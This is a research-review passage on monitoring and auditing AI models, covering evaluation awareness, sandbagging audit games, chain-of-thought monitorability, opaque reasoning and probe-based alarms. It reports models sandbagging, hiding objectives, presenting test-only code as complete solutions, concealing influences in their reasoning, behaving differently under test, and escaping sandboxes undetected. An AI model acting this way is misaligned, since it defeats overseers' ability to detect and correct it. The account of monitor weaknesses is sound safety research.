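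The system card also argues that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the result, since recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Some of the directions may also represent both evaluation awareness and good conduct, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Without steering, the strength of four of the suspect features only weakly predicted which runs of the earlier version would go wrong.

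The experiment found a weakness that the ordinary test had missed, but it didn't identify an objective. Suppressing awareness of the test would worsen the behaviour of both a model that behaves well in order to pass and one that behaves well because the test reminds it to. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already said it couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". The steering experiment measured the size of this kind of effect, which required access to the model's weights.

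The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

### What activations can add

In one sense, activations never contain anything new. Let O be everything the model receives, and A the activations it computes from O. With fixed weights, O completely determines A. Gao states the consequence as

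I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that once someone knows O, learning A doesn't reduce their uncertainty about any outcome Y, such as whether the agent will cheat. Any alarm rule that uses A can be replaced by one that calculates A from O, so with unlimited computation the best monitor of inputs would be at least as good as the best probe.

In practice, activations can reduce the computation a monitor needs and provide information it doesn't otherwise have. A chess position determines who wins with perfect play, but a player who can see the board may still be unable to work out the winner. Similarly, a text monitor has to reach its conclusion from the words, while a probe can use computation the network has already done. Activations would also give new information to a customer of a closed model, who doesn't have the weights and often doesn't have the full input. They would also help an auditor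 who has a transcript but doesn't know whether an honest or a deceptive model wrote it.

A probe that outperforms a text monitor has extracted information more effectively than that particular monitor, given the same data and computing power. Gao cautions that this is not evidence of hidden intent.

### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can also explain the same internal computation in more than one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and excluding the case where both are, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combining the results.

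The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could try every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched them. They tested each match by changing internal values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted, much as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. A successful swap is therefore good evidence that an explanation works, but not that it is the only one that does.

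The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

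One response is that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting and controlling what the network does. That works for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so every perfect explanation predicts the same outputs. In a large model, two explanations might fit every prompt that researchers have tried but predict different outputs for a new one. An auditor might then be unable to tell whether a representation stands for "the code is correct" or "the tests pass", for the same reason that they couldn't tell from the code itself.

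### Audits with different kinds of access

Auditing contests test whether internal access helps in practice, because their organisers know what is hidden in each model. Marks and colleagues published the results of one such contest, Anthropic's auditing game, in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and that the black-box team did not. This result favours wider access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, or to show which part of the access mattered most.

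FAR.AI's example of a team that couldn't find sandbagging models with black-box methods comes from another game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In this game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits or other oddities. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

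The blue team had the most trouble with Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a real, weaker model unless its input began with a password. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked genuine, and the blue team declared it the only one of the five models fit to deploy, even though the team's own deception probes had given Cedar high scores across many tests. The team didn't trust the probes, partly because they also reacted to double negatives, a habit the red team had given to one honest model and one sandbagger. The probes didn't work on Oak, the second sandbagger.

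The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores, which revealed that it had been deliberately underperforming. Honest models sometimes improved too, and the team finished with two of five correct. Later analysis found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time. This training was the most effective method in the game, and it required access to the weights but no reading of activations.

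The rules favoured internal methods because the red team could train its models to defeat outside monitors but not probes. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they could underperform without writing about it. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and prompting the models mostly worked. The final game had only one blue team and five models, too few to give reliable detection rates.

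In the largest comparison, methods that rely on a model's inputs and outputs outperformed methods that inspect its internal computations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to confess to it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

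| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | Outside | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | Outside | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | Outside | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with varied prompts | Outside | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote many different prompts and the investigator received all the results. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator rarely used them well. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

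The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing, tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For document-trained models with stronger training against confessing, those tools made the investigator slightly worse than chat alone. When models with the stronger training had learned from example conversations instead, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. This last group probably most resembles a model that hides its objective well.

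The benefit of internal methods can also depend on what is hidden. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three internal methods helped uncover racial biases, but steering reduced the auditor's success at finding age bias. The models that wrote about their bias more often were the easiest to audit from outside.

Training data is a separate source of evidence, and an auditor might have it but not activations, or the reverse. *AI Integrity* (2026), which discusses hidden triggers and secret loyalties in AI models, recommends combining white-box evaluation with audits of the training data. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, the early training data was usually enough without the natural language autoencoder.

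Tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs can sometimes recover traces of its training data. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. This technique requires more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

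An internal tool did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in one of 16 attempts using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which displayed features related to AI governance. Two of the outside tools did better, with 15 successes each.

Another AuditBench model behaves much like agent B. When it gets an impossible programming problem, it writes code that works only for the test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE displayed a relevant clue, features for competitive programming problems, and the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It missed the behaviour because it never gave the model a problem on which honest code and code written for the tests would differ.

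## Whether written reasoning will stay informative

AuditBench's investigator missed the model that writes code only for the test cases because it never gave that model a problem that would reveal the behavior. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may not need such a problem. In the EPISTEME experiment, the models plainly stated the cheat in 44 of the 49 runs where they cheated. But this monitoring depends on agents continuing to write such things down, and tests from 2026 suggest that the newest models do so less.

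### How researchers measure monitorability

Researchers measure monitorability by choosing a fact they already know about what an agent did during a run and testing how well a monitor can work it out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use tests of this kind from Guan and colleagues (December 2025).

In an intervention test, researchers change part of the agent's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor must identify which steps the agent took, for instance on a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must judge a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the code contains a cheat. In the login repair, a monitor might have to judge whether a comment that the tests are reliable affected the fix, whether the agent worked out the expiry rule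 before editing, and whether the new code works only for the tests.

Intervention tests are awkward to score. Nobody can tell from a single run whether a hint influenced the answer, because the agent might have given the same answer without it. Researchers therefore compare many runs. If the agent gives the hinted answer in a share p₁ of runs with the hint and p₀ of runs without it, they estimate that the hint influenced at least this share of the hinted answers:

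R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose an agent gives a particular answer in 30% of runs without the hint and 75% of runs with it. R is then (75 − 30)/75, or 60%. If the agent's reasoning mentions the hint's influence in only 15% of the hinted runs that give this answer, it discloses that influence in at most a quarter of the cases where it should.

OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

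### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these tests for two of the company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both, and the researchers varied what it could read.

| What the monitor read, besides the input | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
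| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Astra's scores fell mainly because it writes less reasoning. At medium effort, its reasoning is much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, most of the gap closed. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by making the model reason longer, though this would take more computing.

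Length doesn't explain the whole difference. On coding tasks that the model can't complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called its own a way of bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but the milder wording gives a monitor less evidence. In a test using patients' opinions on health questions, the opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave justifications that looked independent of them. This problem persisted in longer texts.

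The better result for actions came in two of the tests from Astra's final answers acknowledging the hint or opinion more often, and in two others from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions, so the improvement in actions doesn't make up for the shorter reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison is harder to interpret when monitorability has also fallen, because fewer flags could also mean that the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

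The cause of the decline is still uncertain. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), The Information reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report and says it didn't intend for Astra to write out its reasoning less often. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

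### Control over what the reasoning contains

Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI measured this by pairing ordinary test questions with such an instruction, for example to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

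In one example, Astra was asked which official was the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question takes only recall, so the example doesn't show that Astra can carry out long reasoning while writing unrelated text. But a monitor reading that text would learn nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

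OpenAI found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. If OpenAI is right, leaving the reasoning ungraded wasn't enough to prevent the change.

AISI also tested Astra before release and found that it followed such instructions in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both models followed them less often in long stretches of reasoning. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries that outsiders relied on were missing.

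Other developers report similar changes. Lindsey describes unwritten problem-solving in Claude Mythos 5.2, and 凤凰网科技 writes that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. In their December 2026 report on AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor and colleagues find that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. The decline isn't uniform. In one sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while the newest model AISI tested did so in 32%, still more than any other earlier model.

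### Whether hard tasks still force reasoning into text

The main reason to expect written reasoning to be informative is that a transformer can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains. AISI measured how much models can do within that limit. It gave them competition math problems and had them answer without writing any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong student would need, and rated each model by the difficulty at which it solved half the problems.

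Before Astra's release, AISI put this figure at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网科技, the December report gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any earlier model. These figures imply a seven- to ninefold increase. AISI cautions that the earlier estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI found a similar improvement in its own tests, including on tasks that demand an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the answer or a tool call.

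These results are consistent with the argument from the transformer's design. A fixed number of layers still limits how many steps can follow one another, but a better-trained model may do more in each step or work on several parts of a problem at once. Models can therefore do some tasks without text that used to require it. Minutes of competition mathematics don't convert directly into minutes of planning an attack, but some misbehaviour clearly doesn't require written reasoning. For example, an agent needs hardly any reasoning to return 28 days for February 2024, a leap year, because a test expects that answer.

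The argument still has support for tasks well beyond the boundary. When OpenAI tested deliberate concealment, Astra could sometimes hide simpler misbehaviour from monitors, but it couldn't hide calculations that it needed written reasoning to complete.

### When the task needs text but the influence doesn't

A model may need written reasoning to finish a task and still leave out the part a monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities into four levels. In its example, a model diagnoses a patient, and a monitor has to tell whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

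| Level | What requires written reasoning | In the diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could diagnose the patient without writing anything |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one unwritten step |
| 2 | The property the monitor is looking for | Age subtly biases the written work and can't affect the answer separately from it |
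| 3 | A sustained stretch of reasoning about that property | The model has to reason at length about age itself |

Earlier studies had found models that followed a hint without mentioning it. A common explanation was that the answer was fixed before the model started writing, and the written reasoning justified it afterwards. To rule this out, Bürger and colleagues gave four open-weight models hard questions with many possible answers. They counted the reasoning as necessary only when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then compared answers with and without an attribute of the case, keeping only attributes that raised the answer's frequency by more than eight percentage points. A language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the attribute's influence.

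On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. Because they needed the written reasoning to reach these answers, they couldn't have been justifying answers they already had, which is how earlier studies explained such omissions. A second experiment also found failures at level 2.

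All of these failures concern influence, or why a model gave an answer. For questions about a model's steps or the properties of its output, researchers had so far demonstrated failures only at level 0. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable at level 3 if the required stretch is long enough. Detection was almost perfect in an earlier experiment that probably reached this level.

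That expectation assumes that nobody has trained the reasoning text directly, that the text is legible, and that the model doesn't have strong control over it. Astra's results cast doubt on the last assumption, at least for shorter texts. The evidence for the failures is also limited, because the tasks were harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour and the models came from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, not from the most capable systems. The method can estimate how often an attribute mattered over many runs, but it can't identify which individual answers the attribute influenced.

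For a coding agent, this suggests relying on written reasoning more to detect complicated plans than to detect biases. An agent that has to plan a complicated intrusion over many steps will probably write some of the plan down. If an agent reviews code more favorably when the author works for a certain company, the preference could affect its verdict without appearing in an otherwise accurate review. An overseer can detect this bias by changing the author's employer and comparing the verdicts, which requires only control of the input.

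AISI takes a similar view. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

### How other kinds of evidence could degrade

*Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May 2026 report by Taylor and colleagues, examines five sources of evidence: reasoning, behaviour, activations, the way systems store memories, and training that makes models more honest. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They rated each by how likely it is to occur before AI fully automates AI research and by how badly it would undermine oversight.

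They regard any single pathway as uncertain but think oversight will probably degrade unless someone intervenes. Arithmetic supports this reasoning. If there were twenty independent pathways, each with only a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real pathways aren't independent, since more capable models would make several of them more likely at once. Some pathways would also do much less damage than others.

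The report describes written reasoning as currently the most informative signal, and among the most persuasive to decision-makers. Monitoring actions alone provides minimal oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but works poorly when the action could be an honest mistake, such as a weak result in a safety experiment. Tests before release become less useful as models learn to recognise them.

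Memory could become a problem for monitoring if agents stop storing their notes in text, as most do now. A future agent might instead store lists of numbers that only the model can use, or keep changing its weights between sessions. If the weights kept changing, an audit would describe the model only as it was that day, and an investigator who wanted to recompute its activations after an incident would need the exact version that had been running.

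If evidence disappears from an agent's written reasoning, internal inspection is the natural replacement. Taylor and colleagues call it "a promising backstop" but judge it too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. The layered monitoring system that OpenAI described five months later fits this assessment, because its only internal layer consists of simple probes.

Honesty training is another possible replacement for written reasoning. A developer might train a model to confess when it has broken a rule, which would add evidence without anyone having to interpret activations. Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models need written reasoning less. Most versions of this training are at an early stage.

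The experts disagreed about whether this training would carry over to real use. A model might learn to be honest in general, or only to confess in situations that resemble its training, and its confessions in those situations wouldn't show which it had learned. The experts also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have. Such concepts would make written reasoning harder to follow and hinder probes, because researchers can't easily label examples of an idea they don't understand.

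The experts also disagreed about honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One difficulty is that a model may suspect it is being tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests at one high effort setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Another disagreement was over whether models that reason in numbers rather than text will replace current ones.

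### Models that reason without text

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that two design changes could quickly make monitoring much harder. One is opaque recurrence, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself and keeps computing without writing. The hypothetical 60-layer model from earlier needed at least nine written tokens for a calculation of 600 successive updates, but it would need none if it could pass its activations through the same layers ten times. The other change is agents communicating through internal numbers instead of messages.

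Researchers compare model designs by their opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of dependent calculations a model can perform without passing through a state that people can interpret. Greater depth lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, but the model may not do so.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a useful test because it doesn't write one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) describes how the model fills a block with random tokens and then revises the whole block, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48. Each revision passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for every position. The model can consider several words for one position or revise an earlier word based on a later one, and the final text may show no trace of this.

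If people can't read those lists, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model that writes in order. The 608,016 figure assumes all 48 revisions, and in normal use the depth may be about a third of that.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the lists contained anything that words couldn't express. At each revision they kept only the eight most probable tokens for each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 conversations, the tokens that passed the probability cut-off were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or one nearby. If these intermediate guesses count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. On an adapted version of Guan and colleagues' tests, the two models were about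 equally monitorable.

So a model can do much of its work between written words and remain about as easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma's design helps because it builds the lists by averaging word vectors, which keeps them close to language. Engels and colleagues warn that another design, or heavy training on final results, could make such states much harder to read. Even readable snapshots don't fully explain how the model reached its answer, because every word in the block can change at each revision. Checking the snapshots also requires internal access, since they don't appear in the finished text.

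Redwood Research wants AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and to have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would include unreleased prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. The outsiders wouldn't necessarily need to see a secret design, because they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability.

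Depth doesn't fully measure communication between agents. An agent could share information without text by giving another agent some of the internal state it stored while reading, and this would add little depth. Depth may also miss changes that come from training. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and it found that this control increased along with the ability to solve problems without writing. Redwood Research suggests also tracking that ability and checking whether a new method improves it faster than the model's overall performance.

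## Whether internal readings make usable alarms

As models write down less of their reasoning, developers will have to rely more on readings of activations, such as the probes OpenAI uses as its first layer of monitoring. A probe is useful as an alarm only if, at a threshold fixed in advance, it flags a good share of harmful runs and almost no harmless ones.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe makes a usable alarm, because AUROC averages over all harmless runs, while the alarm threshold depends only on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a probe gives every harmful run a score of 5, 92% of harmless runs a score of 1, and the other 8% a score of 9. A harmful run outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to flag the harmful runs also flags the 8% of harmless runs that scored 9. A company that can tolerate only 5% false alarms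 has to set the threshold above 9, where the probe detects no harmful runs.

### False alarms over a whole task

A monitor usually takes many readings during one task, and each reading is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is p per reading and the readings are independent, the chance of getting through n readings without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

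1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reading has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five readings, 40% over ten, as in a harmless login repair, and 64% over twenty. To keep the rate for the whole ten-reading task at 5%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.5% per reading. When several agents share a task, each adds more readings.

Readings from the same task are rarely independent. With ten readings that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 5%, if all ten always agree, to 50%, if no two ever give a false alarm in the same task. A developer therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per reading, and Gao points out that collecting more readings doesn't help. The developer has to measure whole tasks, taking the highest score from each harmless task and using those scores to set the threshold.

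### Why certification takes 59 harmless cases

Suppose a developer runs m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score that any of them reached. Only a task that scores higher will set off the alarm. This threshold is too low only if all m tasks happened to score below the level that 5% of harmless tasks exceed. Each task has a 95% chance of scoring below that level, so the chance that they all do is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

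0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the developer needs at least 59 harmless tasks, compared with 29 for a 10% limit and about 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. Ten readings from each of six tasks would not be enough, because they provide only six independent cases.

With exactly 59 cases, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be. On average, about one new harmless task in 60 will exceed the highest of 59 scores, so the actual false-alarm rate will usually be well below 5%, and the alarm will miss harmful tasks that a looser threshold would catch. With 100 cases the developer can use the second-highest score as the threshold, and with 372 the twelfth-highest. This procedure certifies the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, and the certification holds only if the tasks in real use resemble those in the calibration set.

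### An audit of four alarms

Gao tested these requirements on four datasets. Each test compared a probe with a text monitor given the same input, and with a combination of the two. The text monitor used only word patterns for high-stakes requests, but in the other tests it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

| Detection rate with a 5% limit on false alarms | Text monitor | Probe | Both |
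|---|---|---|---|
| User's request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Agent will obey planted instructions | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Web agent will fail its task | No certified threshold | No certified threshold | No certified threshold |

Activations clearly helped with high-stakes requests and refusals, although the text monitor used for comparison on high-stakes requests was weak. The combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on these two tests. Gao had set a target of 80% detection at both the 5% and 10% limits, but neither monitor reached it at either limit.

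The test with planted instructions used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's result contains text meant to hijack the agent. Gao ran a small open-weight model ten times on each case, read its activations just after it received the planted text, and predicted whether it would obey. The table shows results for the main probe, which read only the last token. A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the threshold fixed for a 5% limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

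The threshold had to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case, whereas the AUROC compared single attempts. Grouping ten attempts suits a system that retries its tasks but is too strict for one that runs each task once. When Gao kept only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%. Only 14 bad cases remained, so the 36% is a rough estimate.

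The AgentDojo thresholds also failed to hold on new tasks. At the 10% limit, the main probe gave false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that had a safe attempt (18.7%), and the combined monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of giving that many false alarms. The test had 38 bad cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, and the paper labels it as having too little support.

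For the web agent, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms. Gao's procedure therefore leaves the alarm off. Its false-alarm rate is then zero, and someone who saw only that figure might think the alarm worked perfectly.

Developers can train a probe for the range of false-alarm rates at which it will operate. For refusals, Gao retrained the probe to perform well at rates below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse.

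### Probes against text monitors in working systems

AI companies have had better results with probes trained on much larger collections of examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind cyberattack probes mentioned earlier, and Google has since put such probes into use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's system for weapons-related requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reflection AI probe that reads the activations of the company's Beam model and scores every token of an agent's session for cyber misuse.

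| Test | Text monitor | Harmful cases that got through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack prompts to Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | Probe 8.6%, text 8.6% | Probe 0.7%, text 0.3% |
| Recorded jailbreaks of Claude | Claude Haiku 4.5, trained for the task | Probe about 1.4%, text slightly fewer | 0.1% for both |
| Agent sessions with Beam | Kimi K3, given instructions | Probe 5.9%, text 7.4% | Probe 5.4%, text 5.9% |

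The Anthropic comparison is the fairest of the three because the text monitor was trained on the same kind of examples as the probe. The Gemini and Beam tests compare a specialised probe with a general-purpose language model that was only given instructions. Beam's probe learned from more than a million labelled passages, so its small lead may come from this training rather than reading activations. In Anthropic's test, the probe did slightly worse than the trained Haiku model and better than a trained model about a third of Haiku's size. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text monitors did.

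Probes show no clear advantage in accuracy in these results, which is unsurprising when activations contain no information beyond the model's input. Their main advantage is that they need less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate language model. Kramár and colleagues likewise estimate that their probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model monitor.

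Part of this saving disappears in real use. Alfano and colleagues served Beam to 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors and released each token only after the probe had scored it. Running the probe on the same processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving it to a fifth processor cut the loss in output to 0.6% but lowered output per processor by about a fifth. Both setups still use far less computation than having a second large model read everything.

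### Combining a probe with a text monitor

Probes and text monitors also tend to make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores on jailbreaks matched the Haiku monitor's less closely than two text monitors' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's caught more attacks than using either alone, and more than combining the two text monitors.

Anthropic built its production system on this result. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku monitor. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. Over a month of real traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, a service with 100,000 queries a day would have only about 50 false alarms daily. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version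 in which a text monitor read every exchange.

Anthropic also paid people to attack it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for the company's previous generation of monitors was 0.019. Nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

In Google DeepMind's combination, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent about 8% of cases to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These results are uncertain enough that the methods' ranking could change.

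### Locating harm within a session

A monitor that only has to detect whether a session contains something harmful can do so at the end. To block a single step, it has to find the harmful passage, which Beam's probe did much better than the text monitor. At the same thresholds as in the table, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. It also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), but it still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two at equal false-alarm rates for passages.

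The probe would not always have raised an alarm early enough to prevent harm. In 28% of harmful sessions, its first alarm came after the first harmful passage, and in 6% it raised no alarm. A developer would still need to limit what the agent can do in the time before anyone responds.

The text monitors did better than the probe on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The probe gave a false alarm in 18 of them (0.56%), while Kimi K3, which read each session as a whole, gave one. At the probe's rate, the hypothetical company with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 560 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold reduced the probe's false alarms from 18 to three, but on the main test it also reduced the share of harmful sessions the probe detected from 94% to 80%.

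On isolated cybersecurity requests, too, the better monitor depended on whether ranking or alarm performance was measured. The probe had a higher AUROC than Kimi K3, 0.962 to 0.948, but Kimi did better on average at false-alarm rates below 10%. A company that chose by AUROC would have picked the probe, which was probably the worse alarm for these requests.

### Long inputs

False alarms that add up over many readings are a practical problem for probes on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then hid attacks in prompts that contained whole code bases and were often more than 900,000 tokens long. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the prompt missed 99% of the attacks. An attack that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens barely changes such an average. A more flexible probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

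Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but lets any single harmless token set off a false alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but gave false alarms on 44% of the harmless long prompts. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, while a short attack still stands out. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. On the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the attacks and gave false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless prompts.

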